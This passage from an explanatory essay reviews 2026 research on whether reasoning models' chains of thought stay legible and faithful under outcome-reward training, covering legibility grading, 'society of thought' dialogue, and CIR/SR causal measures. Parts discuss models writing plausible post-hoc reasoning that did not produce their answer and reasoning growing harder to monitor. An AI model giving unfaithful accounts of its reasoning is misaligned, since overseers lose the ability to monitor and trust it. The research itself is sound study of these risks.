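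The scores may somewhat overstate legibility. Emmons and colleagues graded only chains that ended in a correct answer, and their grader, a language model, may understand passages that a person could not. But when they tested the grader on chains they had deliberately degraded, for instance by rewriting them in an invented language, its legibility scores fell to 50% or less.

Training on correctness alone seems to make reasoning slightly harder to read. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) graded legibility with a similar method before and after training. Rewarding only correct answers lowered the score by 2.1 points, while training meant to make the answer depend on the reasoning raised it by 1.5.

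A chain can also consist of clear sentences and still leave out steps that a reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this by giving two weaker models parts of correct chains and having them finish the problems. They collected 84,396 chains from 12 open models.

GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 models, at 81%, but its chains ranked eleventh in how much they helped the weaker models. The same model scored 99.7% for legibility in the grading by Emmons and colleagues. Across all 12, more accurate models tended to write less helpful chains (correlation −0.39), but there were large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and ranked first and third for helpfulness. Their chains were also long and repetitive, so a person might find them tiring even though a small model could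 use them. The 12 models differ in much more than their reinforcement learning, so the correlation can't show that this training made the chains less helpful.

### An argument among several voices

Readable chains of thought often resemble a conversation. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B with an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size. They collected the models' reasoning on 8,262 problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro look for signs of dialogue, such as a question followed by an answer, a change of viewpoint, or a disagreement.

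When asked to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", R1 generated a new version, then an objection that this version added an idea missing from the original. The judge model counted seven voices in R1's chain of thought and one in V3's for the same task. R1's voices included one that offered ideas and one that checked that the meaning was preserved.

Allowing for differences in length, R1's chains were 34.5 percentage points more likely than V3's to include a question followed by an answer, and 21.3 points more likely to include a change of viewpoint. The differences between QwQ-32B and its counterpart were even larger. Kim and colleagues call this pattern a "society of thought". It is a matter of interpretation whether the voices are separate perspectives or only read that way, but the judge was fairly good at counting the speakers in transcripts of real debates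 with the names removed.

The researchers also tested whether the conversational style helps. While a distilled 8-billion-weight model solved Countdown puzzles, they strengthened a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern had a much smaller effect, beating a random non-conversational one by only about 4 points. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results far more often, so much of the benefit may come from checking rather than from dialogue itself.

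### Inherited or newly learned

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), a follow-up by researchers behind that study, claims that nobody trained these models to produce such dialogues. This is doubtful for R1, because DeepSeek chose the model's starter examples for their conversational style. The difference between R1 and V3 may therefore come partly from those examples.

R1-Zero is a better test because it had no starter examples. Over its training, ten words associated with second thoughts, such as "but", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents the late rise as a stage in the model's development. The engineers allowed longer attempts from step 8,200, which may also have contributed.

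Kim and colleagues ran a smaller test with Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion weights. The reward depended 90% on accuracy and 10% on format. Over 250 steps, accuracy on Countdown rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions, answers and disagreements became more common in the model's reasoning. By step 120, the model was referring to itself as "we" and suggesting new approaches after failures. Changes of viewpoint peaked around step 160 and then declined as the model needed fewer of them to reach an answer.

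Reinforcement learning can therefore make dialogue more common without rewarding it directly. Most likely, the model learned the form from human conversation, and reinforcement learning taught it to use that form on problems where a human author would normally publish only a solution. Pretraining text is full of interviews, forum threads and classroom exchanges, and Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen already checked its work and changed course before reinforcement learning.

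The results with Llama-3.2-3B fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on dialogues written by a larger Qwen model and another on ordinary single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the copy trained on dialogues reached 40% and the other about 18%. If reinforcement learning could easily create the conversational habit from nothing, the second copy should have had less trouble catching up. With Qwen, even the version that skipped this fine-tuning eventually caught up, perhaps because it started with more of the habit.

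### Whether the reasoning causes the answer

A chain of thought may be easy to read and still be a false account of how the model reached its answer. A model could settle on an answer as soon as it processes the question, then write a plausible derivation. Even if the derivation were correct, a reader would learn little from it about what produced the answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, propose two measures. The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), tests how much the answer depends on the chain. They cut a chain of $T$ tokens off after each token $k$, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to its eventual answer. The score is

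$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% from the first token to the last, CIR is zero, and the reasoning made no difference. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the chain and 90% for the second, CIR is half the divergence between 10% and 90%.

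The other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the chain contains enough to determine the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient because a chain can pass while leaving out steps.

Neither measure is enough alone. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, repeating "Let me think." improved a model's recall of facts. Such filler affects the answer, so it could have a high CIR, but nobody could work out the answer from it. A clear explanation written after the model has settled on its answer would have a high SR and a CIR near zero.

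Yu and colleagues applied RLVR to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and to Llama-3.2-3B. Their main results come from the 3-billion-weight Qwen model on 40 tasks, including logic puzzles, geometry and operations on grids of numbers. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning short on those tasks hardly changed the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

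The researchers then trained the same model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was about 5 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one measure was high, it did about 18 points better. The model therefore seems not to have needed its written reasoning on the tasks where both measures were low.

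### What a few worked examples change

Yu and colleagues next took eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini. They left out the final answers so that the model would learn how to reason about the task without being taught what to answer.

| Worked examples | CIR after reinforcement learning | SR after reinforcement learning |
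|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. On one task, which requires a series of changes to a grid of numbers, the model previously wrote vague plans. After 64 examples and reinforcement learning, it wrote out the intermediate grids.

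The examples may have helped because the model would rarely have produced such chains on its own, so reinforcement learning had nothing useful to strengthen. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also improved both measures, without any examples and with about the same accuracy. Rewarding SR could encourage a model to copy the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question before scoring.

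On these eight tasks, chains that a reader could check went together with better answers. This complicates the argument in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) that the tokens before an answer can improve performance without meaning anything to a reader, so they don't need to be meaningful if performance is the only goal. That argument may still be true of some other tasks.

### Reading the reasoning to understand a model

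To find out whether an answer is right, a reader can check the chain of thought like any other argument, even if it didn't produce the answer. Explaining why the model gave that answer requires evidence that the chain affected it, such as a change in the answer when the chain is cut short. Clear writing isn't evidence that the chain had an effect.

Task difficulty also matters. Emmons and colleagues chose hard questions because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out steps has to put at least some of its reasoning into the text. Many of the tasks Yu and colleagues used were easy enough for a small model to learn without reasoning. The results from Yu and colleagues are a good reason to distrust the explanations models give on easy tasks, but they are weaker evidence about a long mathematical solution by a much larger model.

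When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it argued that developers can "read the mind" of the model if its hidden chain of thought is faithful and legible. They might, for example, look for signs that the model is manipulating a user. OpenAI did not train the chain to follow company policy or user preferences, because a chain trained to look acceptable would be a less reliable guide to the model's reasoning.

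This avoids one source of distortion, but rewards for correct answers still change the chain of thought, and they don't reward the model for keeping it faithful or legible. OpenAI's argument depends on both conditions. A reward for staying in one language, like DeepSeek's, would help with legibility and need not penalise any particular thought. It is less clear whether a reward for seeming honest or helpful could be equally harmless.

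OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without details of the training, outsiders can't tell whether rewarding correct answers caused this.

### How much of this is still imitation

The claim about imitation is partly right, because the vocabulary, grammar and back-and-forth of conversation mostly survive training on self-generated reasoning. Even when a model mixes languages, it uses languages it learned from people and favours those that were common in its training text.

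Training clearly changes how often the model uses these forms, and where. People say "wait" in conversation, but few written solutions contain it as often as a trained model's do. An Arabic speaker might use some English in a calculation, but would be unlikely to add Persian and Chinese.

There is less evidence that the words change their meaning. Sullivan and Koller give an example from Llama-3.2-1B, which they trained with RLVR on school mathematics. In a problem about the price of grooming a dog, the model wrote about the cost of the dog but used the number for the cost of the grooming. They read this as a shift in what the phrase refers to, though a model with only 1 billion weights could also have made an ordinary mistake.

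Their comparison of repeated training runs is stronger evidence against imitation. Separate runs that started from the same model and problems developed different habits of language. If training had kept pulling the models towards human writing, the runs should have remained similar in language. Sullivan and Koller suggest that, with enough drift, one model might be unable to follow another's reasoning even if both had trained on the same tasks.
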